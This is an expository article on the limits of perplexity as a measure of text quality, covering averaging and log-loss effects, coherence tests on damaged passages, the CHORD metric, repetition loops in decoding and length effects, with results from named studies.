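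The researchers tested the prediction on a small transformer trained only to copy and on Gemma 3 4B, a general language model from Google, using a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew, the probability of correctly continuing the zeros stayed high, the probability of correctly copying the string ending in a one collapsed, and the two log perplexities converged. Gemma's results were noisier because it sometimes predicted the end of its answer too early.

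A copy with one wrong bit in 1,000 is 99.9% correct, so counting correct bits would also hide the mistake. Only judging the string as a whole reveals it. Readers often judge stories as a whole too, and if a detective names the wrong murderer on the last page, the other 80,000 words don't make up for it.

### When perplexity prefers the less accurate model

Averaging isn't the only problem that Veličković and colleagues describe. Consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two answers and is right a fraction a of the time. It always gives its chosen answer the same probability c, its confidence. When it is right, the correct answer has probability c, and when it is wrong, 1 − c. The average log loss is

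L = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

The table applies this formula to five models. The last column is ac + (1 − a)(1 − c), the chance that the model answers correctly if it samples from its probabilities instead of always choosing the likelier answer.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Average log loss (nats) | Correct when sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.362 | 74% |
| B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.378 | 91% |
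| C | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.279 | 85% |
| D | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.551 | 58% |
| E | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.431 | 71% |

Model B is more accurate than model A, but its loss is higher. Each mistake has a loss of 4.6 nats for B and 1.6 for A. At a confidence of 0.99, B would need about 92.3% accuracy to match A's loss. As confidence approaches certainty, the accuracy needed approaches 100%, because a single mistake made with complete certainty has an infinite loss.

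The ranking can also be wrong when a model is underconfident. Model D is more accurate than model E, but it assigns such low probabilities to its predictions that its loss is higher. A developer could make D more confident and noticeably less accurate, and still see perplexity fall.

Model C is as accurate as B, its confidence matches its accuracy, and it has the lowest loss of the five. If every model were calibrated like this, the more accurate one would always have the lower loss in this setting. Perplexity ranks the models' accuracy wrongly here when they are miscalibrated to different degrees. But B would still give the correct answer more often than C if both sampled their answers, so the model with the lowest loss doesn't necessarily make the fewest mistakes in the text it generates.

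To see how often this happens in training, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to say whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a task called parity. The training strings had at most 16 bits. They saved the model every 100 steps for 5,000 steps and tested each version on new strings. On strings of the training lengths, log perplexity and accuracy had a correlation of −0.94, so perplexity was a good guide to which version was most accurate. On strings of 128 bits the correlation was positive, so versions with lower perplexity tended to be less accurate. The most accurate version on the long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was among the most confident.

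The saved versions came from a single training run on an artificial task with one right answer. Ordinary prose usually allows several good next words, so accuracy has a less clear meaning there. The experiment is most relevant where a text has one right continuation, such as the name of Anna's brother. In those places, a model that spreads its probability across several names may have lower perplexity than one that is usually right but occasionally confident and wrong.

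### Is the average or the logarithm at fault?

Fang and colleagues argued that perplexity fails on long texts because the average includes too many irrelevant tokens, not because the logarithmic score is flawed. Their LongPPL keeps the logarithm and changes only which tokens count, and this turned a negligible correlation into a strong one.

Veličković and colleagues agree that averaging causes problems. They acknowledge that their proof about copying depends mostly on averaging, and that LongPPL would not necessarily have the same problem. But they argue that the logarithm is also a cause, because the comparison of models A and B involves no irrelevant tokens. A would have the lower perplexity even if every token were a key token.

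Fixing one of these problems can also make the other worse. Averaging over only the key tokens makes a lost thread visible, but it gives more weight to the logarithm's large penalty for a confident mistake. A mistake that adds 12 nats to the total loss raises the average over 1,000 tokens by only 0.012 nats. The same mistake on one of ten key tokens raises their average by 1.2 nats and more than triples LongPPL. This may be why LongPPL sometimes jumped so high on texts with few key tokens.

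Whether that penalty is a flaw depends on the purpose of the score. Someone who needs reliable probabilities should want a model to lose heavily for being certain and wrong. To measure how often a model gets an earlier fact right, one could drop the logarithm and count how often the correct token is the most probable one at the key positions. On natural text, the evidence so far is stronger against averaging than against the logarithm. LongPPL kept the logarithm and tracked long-context performance in two quite different sets of models, while the case against the logarithm rests on a two-answer formula and one small model trained on parity.

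## Does perplexity rise when a text stops making sense?

A few badly predicted tokens can have little effect on an average, as in the story about Anna's brother. To find out whether the average also hides real incoherence, researchers take a passage that makes sense, change it so that it no longer does, and compare the perplexity of the two versions. Both versions share a topic, a style and most of their words, so the comparison removes many other influences on perplexity.

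### Comparing a passage with its damaged copy

Suppose that a 300-token story introduces Mary as a vegetarian, and that a 15-token sentence near the end has her order a cheeseburger. To make a coherent version, we could have her order a salad. But then we would be comparing two different sentences, and a cheeseburger may be harder to predict than a salad in any story. It is better to keep the sentence and change the introduction, so that Mary loves fast food. The effect of the incoherence is then

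effect = ln P(c | o₁) − ln P(c | o₂)

where c is the sentence about the cheeseburger, o₁ is the text before it in the coherent version, and o₂ is the text before it in the incoherent one.

The choice of which tokens to score matters just as much. If the conflict doubles the perplexity of the 15-token sentence, the perplexity of the whole story rises by only 3.5%. The losses on the two introductions could easily differ by more than the 10.4 nats that the conflict adds, and the incoherent story might then have the lower perplexity. Scoring only the critical sentence avoids this problem, but the evaluator has to know where the conflict is, and nobody knows that for text a model has just written.

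### Shuffled sentences

Regina Barzilay and Mirella Lapata introduced the most common test of this kind in 2008. A program receives a document and a copy with its sentences in random order, and must identify the original. In *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained the model RoBERTa on this task for ten minutes and reached 97.8% accuracy on *Wall Street Journal* articles. They suspected that it had learned to recognise shuffling rather than coherence, so they proposed using only models that have never trained on shuffled text. For GPT-2, this means computing the probability of both versions and labelling the less probable one as shuffled.

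| GPT-2 version | News | Legal texts | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 47.2% | 92.0% | 74.8% |
| Medium | 91.2% | 98.6% | 88.9% |
| Large | 73.2% | 99.3% | 90.6% |

Shuffling a text usually makes it less probable, but the results on news are erratic. The base model did no better than chance (50%), and the large model did worse than the medium one, which doesn't fit the researchers' conclusion that larger models do better.

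Laban and colleagues then made the test harder by shuffling blocks of several sentences. A 20-sentence document has 19 joins between sentences, and an ordinary shuffle breaks nearly all of them. Shuffling it in blocks of five sentences breaks at most three. People still picked out the shuffled news articles about 95% of the time, although larger blocks took them longer. The medium GPT-2's average accuracy fell from 94.5% to 77.9%, and on Reddit stories it fell to 53.8%. Much of its earlier accuracy therefore depended on the combined effect of many broken joins.

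Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, looked more closely at where the extra loss occurs. They used 1,871 five-sentence stories and the smallest GPT-2, and measured surprisal, which is log loss in bits. Shuffling all five sentences raised the story's surprisal in 86% of cases. Shuffling only the first four raised the surprisal of the fifth in 50% of cases. On dialogues the figures were 96% and 72%. Some shuffled openings still ended with a sentence that the last one could sensibly follow, so not every item was damaged. Even so, the order of events hardly affected how well this model predicted a story's ending. The rise over the whole story may have come largely from more local faults, such as a story that opens with *He* before naming anyone.

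### Breaking one link at a time

Shuffling disturbs reference, time and cause together, so it can't show which of them matters to the score. Beyer and colleagues therefore built or adapted tests that each change one thing. They ran them on GPT-2 and on DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 with further training on Reddit conversations. The figures below are the shares of pairs in which the damaged version had the higher average surprisal:

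| Change | Scored text | GPT-2 | DialoGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong ending to a story | The ending | 61% | 57% |
| Wrong person named in place of a pronoun | Whole sentence | 53% | 55% |
| Wrong person named in place of a pronoun | Words after the name | 59% | 57% |
| Pronoun replaced by the full phrase | Sentence with the phrase | 42–56% | 36–51% |
| Connective replaced by another | Words after the connective | 28–100% | 37–100% |
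| Speaker contradicts an earlier statement | The second statement | not tested | 59% |

The second and third rows use the same sentences. In one, city councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because *the councilmen* or *the demonstrators* feared violence. Scoring only the words after the choice, here *feared violence*, worked slightly better than scoring the whole sentence, which fits the arithmetic about Mary.

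A low percentage in this table doesn't always mean that the model failed. Repeating *the man at the top of the ladder* where a pronoun would do is clumsy but still makes sense, and a phrase copied from the previous sentence is easy to predict, which lowers the average surprisal. The 28% comes from replacing *as*, in the sense of "because", with *since*, which can also mean "because". GPT-2 failed more clearly when *although* replaced the same causal *as*. Its surprisal rose in only 44% of cases, even though the change reverses the logic. Replacing *since* where it meant "from that time on" raised GPT-2's surprisal at least 94% of the time.

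The contradiction test placed a statement such as "I am a kindergarten teacher" after a claim to be a nurse. In one version of each pair the same speaker made both statements, and in the other the speaker changed between them. The score over 4,041 pairs was 59%, slightly better than chance. Some pairs were poor contradictions, because a teacher, for example, can use nursing skills as a volunteer.

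In *OpenMEVA*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested metrics for generated stories, including GPT-2 perplexity, on text damaged in eight ways. They also made harmless edits, such as replacing a word with a synonym, which should not change a good metric's score. Most of the metrics responded to unrelated words and repeated sentences, but not to inconsistencies or events in the wrong order. Even a few typos or synonyms changed their scores.

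### When a mistake looks right

A single word can be enough to measure the effect of context. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, gave ten language models short Dutch stories written for experiments on human readers. In one, Megan eats one piece of fruit but not another, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The researchers measured surprisal at the word *apple*:

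| Megan ate | She did not eat | Does *again* make sense? | Surprisal at *apple* |
|---|---|---|---|
| a yellow apple | a green apple | yes | lowest |
| a yellow apple | a green pear | yes | second lowest |
| a yellow pear | a green apple | no | second highest |
| a yellow pear | a green pear | no | highest |

All ten models showed this order. Part of the effect is repetition, because a word that has already appeared becomes more probable. But the two middle rows each mention an apple once before, and surprisal is higher in the incoherent story even though it mentions the apple more recently. The models' probabilities therefore reflected who ate what, at least to some extent. In a parallel experiment with *too* in place of *again*, however, the six Dutch-only models had about the same surprisal in the two middle rows.

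The difference between the last two rows shows a coherence illusion. Both stories are equally incoherent, but mentioning an apple that Megan didn't eat lowers the surprisal of the mistake. People are prone to the same illusion, and in two of the experiments surprisal predicted how long readers looked at the critical words. Surprisal can therefore track whether a passage seems right on a quick reading rather than whether it is coherent.

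### The vegetarian and the cheeseburger

Mary comes from *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025), which applies the paired design to whole stories. Eighteen of its 25 story pairs came from earlier psychological research, and the researchers wrote the other seven with help from Anthropic's model Claude. The two versions of a story share an introduction, a target sentence and an ending, and differ only in a passage before the target, which makes the target either sensible or contradictory. In 15 pairs, a character acts against an established trait, as Mary does. In the other ten, an event conflicts with the setting, as when a man puts on old jeans for dinner at a formal restaurant.

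In all six models tested, the target sentence had a higher average perplexity in the incoherent version. These are the averages for the original 18 pairs, with the incoherent figure divided by the coherent one in the ratio columns:

| Model | Trait conflict | Ratio | Setting conflict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 → 11.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 → 35.8 | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 → 11.7 | 1.9 | 16.0 → 31.3 | 2.0 |
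| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.2 → 9.3 | 1.5 | 16.4 → 25.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.1 → 13.3 | 2.2 | 14.5 → 27.6 | 1.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 12.1 → 22.3 | 1.8 | 39.8 → 84.3 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 9.7 → 16.8 | 1.7 | 23.7 → 49.8 | 2.1 |

de Langis and colleagues concluded that the models were more sensitive to setting conflicts, because perplexity rose by more points. But the target sentences in those stories were harder to predict even when they made sense. Perplexity is an exponential, so the same rise in log loss adds more points to a higher starting figure. The ratios, which correspond to differences in log loss, are similar for the two kinds of conflict, and in two of the six models the trait conflicts have the larger one. The perplexity figures alone are therefore weak evidence for the asymmetry.

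The researchers found further support for this when they trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property from a model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes at each token). The probes also did better on setting conflicts. Human readers spent about the same time on both kinds of target sentence.

The researchers also asked the models directly how coherent each story was. The next table compares how accurately the different methods separated coherent from incoherent stories:

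| Model | Perplexity of target | Probe at target | Probe at end of story | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 85% | 67% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88% | 94% | 82% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69% | 80% | 68% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83% | 96% | 82% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 85% | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 84% | 63% | 74% |

Perplexity beat the model's own answer in every case except Qwen2.5 7B. On a seven-point scale, that model's average rating was 6.63 for coherent stories and 6.61 for incoherent ones. The last two models in the table write out their reasoning before answering, but this didn't reliably help, and Qwen3 sometimes wrongly flagged consistent details.

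The comparison favours perplexity and the probe at the target because the evaluator chose which sentence to measure, while the model had to judge the whole story. The probe had also been trained on labelled examples. In every model, the probe was less accurate at the last token of the story than at the target. The information about the conflict might have been lost by then, or it might have remained at the earlier tokens, where the model could still access it.

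### Perplexity and ratings of whole paragraphs

Most evaluators don't know which sentence to check. Sartor, Dell'Orletta and Venturi, in *Coherence Evaluation in Italian Language Models*, scored whole paragraphs and compared the scores with human ratings. Their dataset has 1,064 paragraphs of four or five sentences, half from Italian TEDx talks and half from Wikipedia. About a third were intact. In the rest, the dataset's creators had swapped two sentences or replaced one with a different sentence. At least ten native speakers rated each paragraph from 1 to 5.

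The study covers 15 small models, but the researchers calculated ordinary perplexity only for the three autoregressive ones. The correlation between perplexity and the ratings was −0.46 for Minerva, −0.39 for GroGPT and −0.27 for GePpeTto. GroGPT and GePpeTto have the same number of parameters, so size doesn't explain why their correlations differ.

The researchers also tried measuring how far apart in meaning neighbouring sentences were. This worked best with sentence encoders, models that turn a whole sentence into one list of numbers, and the best of them reached −0.45. For GroGPT perplexity was much the better method, and for GePpeTto it was slightly worse. The best method therefore depended on the architecture and even on the individual model, but the type of text mattered most. Here are Minerva's correlations for each kind of paragraph:

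| Source | Intact | Two sentences swapped | One sentence replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEDx | −0.45 | −0.51 | −0.39 |
| Wikipedia | −0.18 | −0.32 | −0.26 |

Perplexity correlated almost as strongly with the ratings of intact talks as with those of damaged ones. Much of the correlation must therefore come from ordinary differences between paragraphs, perhaps including how clearly the speaker talked, rather than from the damage. Perplexity did have an advantage on Wikipedia paragraphs with swapped sentences. Swapping sentences leaves the topic unchanged, and none of the measures of distance between sentences correlated significantly with the ratings of these paragraphs.

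Mixing sources can also make a model's scores seem to match human ratings more closely than they do. Raters and models both tended to score Wikipedia above the talks. For one multilingual model, a score similar to perplexity had a correlation of −0.45 with the ratings over the whole dataset, but only −0.32 within the talks and −0.25 within Wikipedia.

### Nine kinds of damage and a harmless rewrite

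If an edit makes a text incoherent and its perplexity changes, the cause may be the incoherence or just the editing. Liu and colleagues addressed this in September 2026 when they introduced CHORD, a measure of the distance between generated and human text. They took 500 passages of 100 to 400 words from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit and damaged them in nine ways. As a control, a language model paraphrased up to three sentences in each passage without changing their meaning. The same model produced four kinds of damage (contradictions, reversed causes, broken transitions and digressions), also in up to three sentences. Simple rules produced the other five.

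To put different metrics on a common scale, the researchers calculated

z = (s − μ₀) / σ₀

For perplexity, s is the size of the difference in average log perplexity between the edited passages and a set of other human passages. μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of 200 such differences, each measured between two randomly drawn sets of human passages. A z near zero means the edited passages differ from human text no more than human texts differ from one another.

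A large z is not enough, because a harmless paraphrase could produce one too. The researchers counted damage as detected only if its z was reliably higher than that of the heaviest paraphrasing, with a 95% interval for the difference lying entirely above zero. The table shows the most severe version of each kind of damage. GPT-2-large supplied the perplexities:

| Edit | Perplexity z | CHORD z |
|---|---|---|
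| Harmless paraphrase | 1.4 | 6.0 |
| Cause and effect reversed | 0.8 | 25.6 |
| Contradiction | 1.1 | 84.3 |
| Broken transition | 0.5 | 331 |
| Digression from the topic | 1.8 | 79.7 |
| Sentences reordered | 7.4 | 358 |
| Words shuffled within sentences | 46.9 | 740 |
| Sentences repeated | 62.4 | 857 |
| Sentences from diffusion models mixed in | 62.4 | 1,150 |
| Sentences from other documents mixed in | 35.9 | 1,082 |

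A contradiction was slightly less unusual than a harmless paraphrase, as measured by perplexity. Across all levels of severity, perplexity detected none of the 12 conditions in the first group of damage (reversed causes, contradictions, broken transitions and digressions), but 26 of the 28 in the second group.

The amount of editing doesn't explain the result, although the second group included much heavier damage, up to every sentence in a passage. Shuffling the words in only a tenth of the sentences, usually one or two per passage, gave a z of 6.2. Replacing a tenth of the sentences with sentences from other documents gave 10.7. Reordering sentences was harder to detect, with a z of 1.9 when a tenth of them moved.

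The wording of the new sentences may matter more. A sentence from another document changed perplexity but a broken transition did not, although both interrupt the text with something that doesn't belong. One of the broken transitions added that "the moon is made of green cheese", which is unrelated to the passage but is a familiar phrase, so most of its words are easy to predict. Sentences written by a language model may also be more predictable than the human ones they replace, which would offset a rise caused by the incoherence.

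The z score doesn't show whether perplexity rose or fell, because it uses only the size of the difference. Perplexity almost certainly rises when words are out of order. It probably falls when sentences repeat, as it does for looping continuations, so an evaluator who treats low perplexity as good would probably have preferred the damaged text, despite its z of 62.4.

### How CHORD reads hidden states

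CHORD doesn't use token probabilities. It inserts each passage into a prompt to state the passage's meaning "in one word", considering its coherence and the order of its ideas. A language model, by default the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, processes the prompt without generating an answer. CHORD then takes the hidden state at the prompt's last token in the third-to-last layer, which represents the passage as a point in a space with 5,120 dimensions.

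CHORD then compares the cloud of points for the generated texts with the cloud for human texts. The similarity of two points a and b is

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

This is 1 for identical points and approaches 0 as they move apart. The researchers set σ to the median distance between human passages. The score, a standard statistic called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is

CHORD = average k within the generated set + average k within the human set − 2 × average k between the sets

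If both sets come from the same distribution, points are about as similar across the sets as within them, so the score is close to zero. The score grows as the sets move apart. CHORD therefore compares collections of texts and can't identify which passage is incoherent or where the incoherence occurs.

With the largest model, CHORD detected all nine kinds of damage at full severity. Across all severities, it detected 38 of 40 conditions and missed only the milder reversals of cause and effect. The main results held when a model from a different company made the edits, so CHORD wasn't merely responding to the style of a related model.

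Liu and colleagues also asked the same Qwen model to rate each passage for coherence from 0 to 10. All nine kinds of damage were detectable in the average ratings, with a z of 16.2 for contradictions, compared with 0.3 for harmless paraphrases. The ratings may have worked better here than for the stories about Mary and others because an average over hundreds of passages can reveal a small, steady difference that would be unreliable for a single story, and because this model was newer.

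### Continuations and human judges

The same researchers tested CHORD on text that models had written. Their comparison of greedy decoding with ordinary sampling, on continuations of web pages, also covered high-temperature sampling and two diffusion models, SEDD and MDLM. The other machine continuations came from GPT-2-medium:

| Continuation | CHORD z | Generative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.1 | 27.7 |
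| Nucleus sampling | 58.3 | 16.6 |
| High-temperature sampling | 145.3 | 68.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 216.9 | 2.9 |
| SEDD | 244.1 | 113.0 |
| MDLM | 291.1 | 155.3 |

If we rank by lowest perplexity, greedy decoding comes first and human writing third. If we instead rank the methods by how close their log perplexity is to the human value, the order matches CHORD's, except that greedy decoding drops to last. So perplexity is informative here, but only relative to the human score. Each set had only 80 continuations.

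The 0.88 correlation between perplexity and existing human judgements of which texts made sense also depends on this reference point. Liu and colleagues ranked the eight GPT-2 settings by how close their perplexity was to that of human text, rather than by lowest perplexity. CHORD's correlation was 0.98, and it agreed with people on 27 of the 28 pairs of settings. With only eight settings, the gap between 0.88 and 0.98 is weak evidence that CHORD is better.

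Matching the perplexity of human text does not guarantee coherence either. In a further comparison, models wrote without being given an opening, and two people compared 60 of the texts with human ones without knowing which was which. They agreed on 49 of the 60 pairs. They preferred the human text in 48% of judgements against GPT-2 and 89% against diffusion models and their relatives. CHORD also ranked GPT-2 above that group. LangFlow, one of the relatives, had a generative perplexity of 18.98, almost the same as human text at 18.94, but the judges preferred the human text in 95% of its comparisons and called the rest ties. One LangFlow sample repeated fragments of photo captions about the football club Arsenal.

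### Missing information or a poor summary?

Perplexity may have failed to detect the contradictions for one of two reasons. GPT-2-large may have given the contradictory words almost the same probabilities as in a sensible passage, in which case no way of averaging them would reveal the contradictions. Or the probabilities may have changed, but too little to stand out in an average over the whole passage.

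The comparison with CHORD can't separate these explanations, because it changes the model as well as the score. GPT-2-large has 774 million parameters, while CHORD's default Qwen model has 27 billion. When Liu and colleagues applied CHORD's measure of distance to GPT-2's hidden states, it detected only three of the nine kinds of damage. A better way of extracting the hidden states raised GPT-2-large's total to 24 of the 40 conditions, far below Qwen's 38. Size also mattered within the Qwen family, where a 9-billion-parameter version missed reversals of cause and effect at every layer the researchers tried.

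The tests by Beyer and colleagues also suggest that small models lack some of the information. These tests scored only the ending of each story, so the rest of the text couldn't dilute the result, yet the smallest GPT-2 gave the right ending the better score just 61% of the time.

For larger models, the problem lies more in averaging over the whole passage. In the study by de Langis and colleagues, the perplexity of the target sentence alone separated coherent from incoherent stories with 69% to 88% accuracy, so the contradictions did affect the token probabilities. A direct test would be to compute the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's perplexity on CHORD's damaged passages, first over the whole passage and then over only the altered sentences. If only the second score revealed the contradictions, averaging would be the cause.

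A high loss at the point where a story stops making sense shows only that the words were unexpected, as they would also be in a good plot twist. De Langis and colleagues point out that their probes might also have detected unexpectedness rather than incoherence, and that their stories can't be used to tell the two apart. Doing so would require stories in which something unlikely but consistent happens, such as a vegetarian ordering a cheeseburger for a friend.

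## Why the most probable text is not the best text

The text with the lowest perplexity is not necessarily the most coherent, even though incoherence often raises perplexity at the point where it occurs. In open-ended writing, searches for the most probable continuation tend to produce loops, as they did in Su and Collier's comparison of decoding methods. Developers have long used the same searches in translation, where the source sentence largely determines the output.

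### What a search for probable text finds

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, had the large GPT-2 continue openings of up to 40 tokens from web pages. They compared several decoding methods, and GPT-2 scored its own text. "Loops" in the table is the share of passages that ended with a phrase repeated at least three times:

| Source of the continuation | Perplexity | Loops |
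|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 1.48 | 28.9% |
| Greedy search | 1.50 | 73.7% |
| Top-k sampling (40 tokens), low temperature | 3.48 | 8.9% |
| Top-k sampling (40 tokens) | 6.88 | 0.8% |
| Human | 12.38 | 0.3% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.4% |
| Sampling from all tokens | 22.73 | 0.2% |

A low temperature makes sampling favour probable tokens more strongly. Beam search soon began repeating the name of a Mexican university when it was used to continue a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes.

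GPT-2 gave the human continuations far less probability per token than the loops. Beam search doesn't examine every possible text, so it might have missed a good continuation with an even higher probability, but a more thorough search didn't help. When the beam kept 64 or more candidates, the two largest versions of GPT-2 tended to stop right after the opening. Every extra token lowers the probability of a text, so the most probable continuation may be empty.

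Sampling from all tokens has the opposite problem, because it produces text that is less probable than human text. GPT-2's average log loss was 3.12 nats on its own samples and 2.52 on human text, which shows that GPT-2 didn't match the human distribution. Holtzman and colleagues blame the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together get too much probability. Once sampling picks one of them, it becomes part of the context and can make the rest of the text less coherent. For example, one sample about whales mentioned an "umidauda", apparently meant to be a species of bird.

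Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, such as 95%, and samples only from those. The set may contain one token after *the United States of* and hundreds after *She opened the*, whereas top-k sampling keeps the same number in both places. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) later gave a theoretical reason why such methods work, proving that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability.

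Log loss also varies more from token to token in human text than in the loops. Nearly every token in a loop is easy to predict, while human text alternates between easy and hard tokens, and the probability rarely stays high for several tokens in a row.

### How repetition feeds itself

A loop can begin with an ordinary repetition. In the whale example, the beam search output stated that the number of stranded whales had risen by more than 50 per cent in the past year, then restated this in the same sentence. Names and phrases recur in real text, so a model learns to give a phrase more probability once it has appeared. If copying the phrase becomes the most probable option, greedy search copies it. The context then contains two copies, which makes a third even more probable.

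Holtzman and colleagues measured this feedback directly and found that the probability of a phrase rose with each repetition. It happened with the vast majority of phrases they tried, whatever their length, and even with phrases they had sampled at random. Here are invented losses for a ten-token sentence that a program keeps repeating:

| Copy | Loss of this copy (nats) | Perplexity of the text so far |
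|---|---|---|
| 1st | 30 | 20.1 |
| 2nd | 12 | 8.2 |
| 3rd | 4 | 4.6 |
| 4th | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 5th | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 10th | 0.5 | 1.7 |

The first copy accounts for most of the total loss, and each later copy adds ten tokens to the average at almost no cost.

Random sampling can escape from a repetition loop early on. If each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.9, sampling repeats the whole sentence only 35% of the time. At 0.99 per token, it does so 90% of the time. Greedy search repeats the sentence in both cases because it always picks the most probable token.

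The model's prediction may be reasonable, because a person who had read the same sentence four times in a row would probably expect a fifth. But it is a mistake to use that prediction as a measure of quality when the search itself created the repetition.

### Readers' ratings across the range

In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how readers' opinions of text vary with its probability between the extremes of loops and gibberish. They had crowd workers rate 100 GPT-2 continuations with widely varying probabilities. Every continuation was exactly 30 tokens long, so length could not affect the comparison.

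Quality rose with probability until the log probability of the continuation reached about −58, and then fell. Assuming natural logarithms, the peak corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.9. The researchers called the fall beyond it the "likelihood trap". Their examples, converted to perplexities in the same way, show both ends of the range:

| Subject of the opening | Continuation | Log probability | Perplexity |
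|---|---|---|---|
| Football team | Repeats the opening | −14 | 1.6 |
| Football team | Reasonable | −74 | 11.8 |
| Phone menu | Repeats the opening | −23 | 2.2 |
| Phone menu | Reasonable | −86 | 17.6 |
| Phone menu | Gibberish | −229 | 2,070 |

The peak is not the same target for every opening, because the usual range of probabilities varied greatly between openings. For some openings, nearly half of GPT-2's samples were more probable than the cutoff. Raters agreed only weakly when they compared pairs of continuations, and they were judging overall quality rather than coherence.

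Zhang and colleagues then tried to use the curve to write better text. Their program drew whole continuations from GPT-2, rejected any beyond the peak and favoured the more probable of the rest. It did worse than every ordinary decoding method they tested. In another experiment, they paired samples that had the same total probability but came from different methods. Raters clearly preferred samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 to those drawn without adjustment. So two continuations of the same length and perplexity can differ in quality.

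### Typical text

Information theory explains why the most probable text can be so unlike ordinary text, even when the model is perfect. In the language of colours, each word is *red* with probability 0.8 and *green* or *blue* with probability 0.1 each. The most probable 100-word text is *red* repeated 100 times. Its perplexity is 1.25, and it is about 10¹⁸ times as probable as any particular text with 80 reds, the average number.

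Yet the all-red text would almost never appear, because its probability is about 2 in 10 billion. More than 10²⁶ different texts have exactly 80 reds, and together they have a probability of about 10%. About 99% of the 100-word texts the language produces contain between 70 and 90 reds. Their perplexities lie between 1.5 and 2.3, a range that includes the language's perplexity floor of 1.89.

Shannon proved a general version of this in 1948. For a long text x of n tokens drawn from a distribution q, under fairly broad conditions,

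−(1/n) ln q(x) ≈ entropy of q per token

with a probability that approaches 1 as the text gets longer. Texts that satisfy this are *typical*. The most probable text usually isn't typical, because its loss per token is too low. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the continuations beyond the peak together had less than 0.5% of GPT-2's probability. Ordinary sampling therefore almost never produced one, but a search for high probability heads straight for them.

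Even with a better model, searching for the most probable text can produce poor text. A perfect model of the colour language still gives its highest probability to 100 reds. For real language, Holtzman and colleagues suggest a further reason, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. People avoid stating the obvious, so they tend not to choose words the reader could have predicted.

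A good text should be typical of human writing, not just of the model that produced it. Plain samples from GPT-2 are typical of GPT-2, but in the study by Zhang and colleagues they had lower quality than samples from every other method except the study's own rejection method. Nobody knows the exact distribution of human writing, and matching its average perplexity is a weak test, as LangFlow's samples showed. A text that is half a loop with a perplexity of 1.5 and half gibberish with a perplexity of 100 has an overall perplexity of 12.2, almost exactly the human figure in the first table.

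### Length, repeated words and a missing full stop

Perplexity can vary with a text's length for reasons that have little to do with quality or decoding. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) used the large GPT-2 model to score 2,786 texts from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. They reasoned that a good measure of quality should give all these texts similar scores. But most texts under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens.

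Short texts have high perplexity because a large share of their tokens have little context. One sentence about the emperor Nero had a perplexity of 77.3, and the next sentence, scored separately, had 187.9. Scored together, they had a perplexity of 60.6, because the first sentence made the second easier to predict.

The researchers then repeated the last few tokens of each text:

| Repeated part | Extra copies | Mean perplexity | Texts whose perplexity rose |
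|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 412.0 | |
| Last token | 1 | 235.4 | 70% |
| Last token | 3 | 87.8 | 25% |
| Last 10 tokens | 1 | 35.7 | 2% |
| Last 10 tokens | 12 | 4.8 | 0% |

Repeating a single token raised perplexity in 70% of the texts, as the last column shows, although Wang and colleagues conclude that even one repeated token lowers it. The mean did fall, probably because a few very short texts with enormous perplexities dominated it. By contrast, repeating the last ten tokens once lowered perplexity in 98% of the texts. The extra length accounts for some of this, but perplexity fell most where the repeats were easiest to predict.

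Removing only the final punctuation mark raised the mean perplexity from 169 to 280. The earlier example *She was drenched within minutes.* shows the arithmetic. Its six tokens had a total loss of 13.2 nats, for a perplexity of 9.0. If the full stop contributed 0.2 nats, removing it leaves 13.0 nats over five tokens, and perplexity rises to 13.5 although the other predictions are unchanged. In a 100-token text with the same average loss, removing the full stop would raise perplexity by only about 2%.

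### Carrots and steered models

Perplexity is a standard check for whether *steering* has damaged a model's text. Steering changes a model's internal activations while it writes, for example to make it write about a chosen subject. Researchers expect damage to raise perplexity, but strong steering often causes repetition, which lowers it. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) steered models towards subjects such as yoga and found that every method they tested led to repetition at high strength. In one case, a sentence about a favourite song turned into the word "Yoga" repeated over and over.

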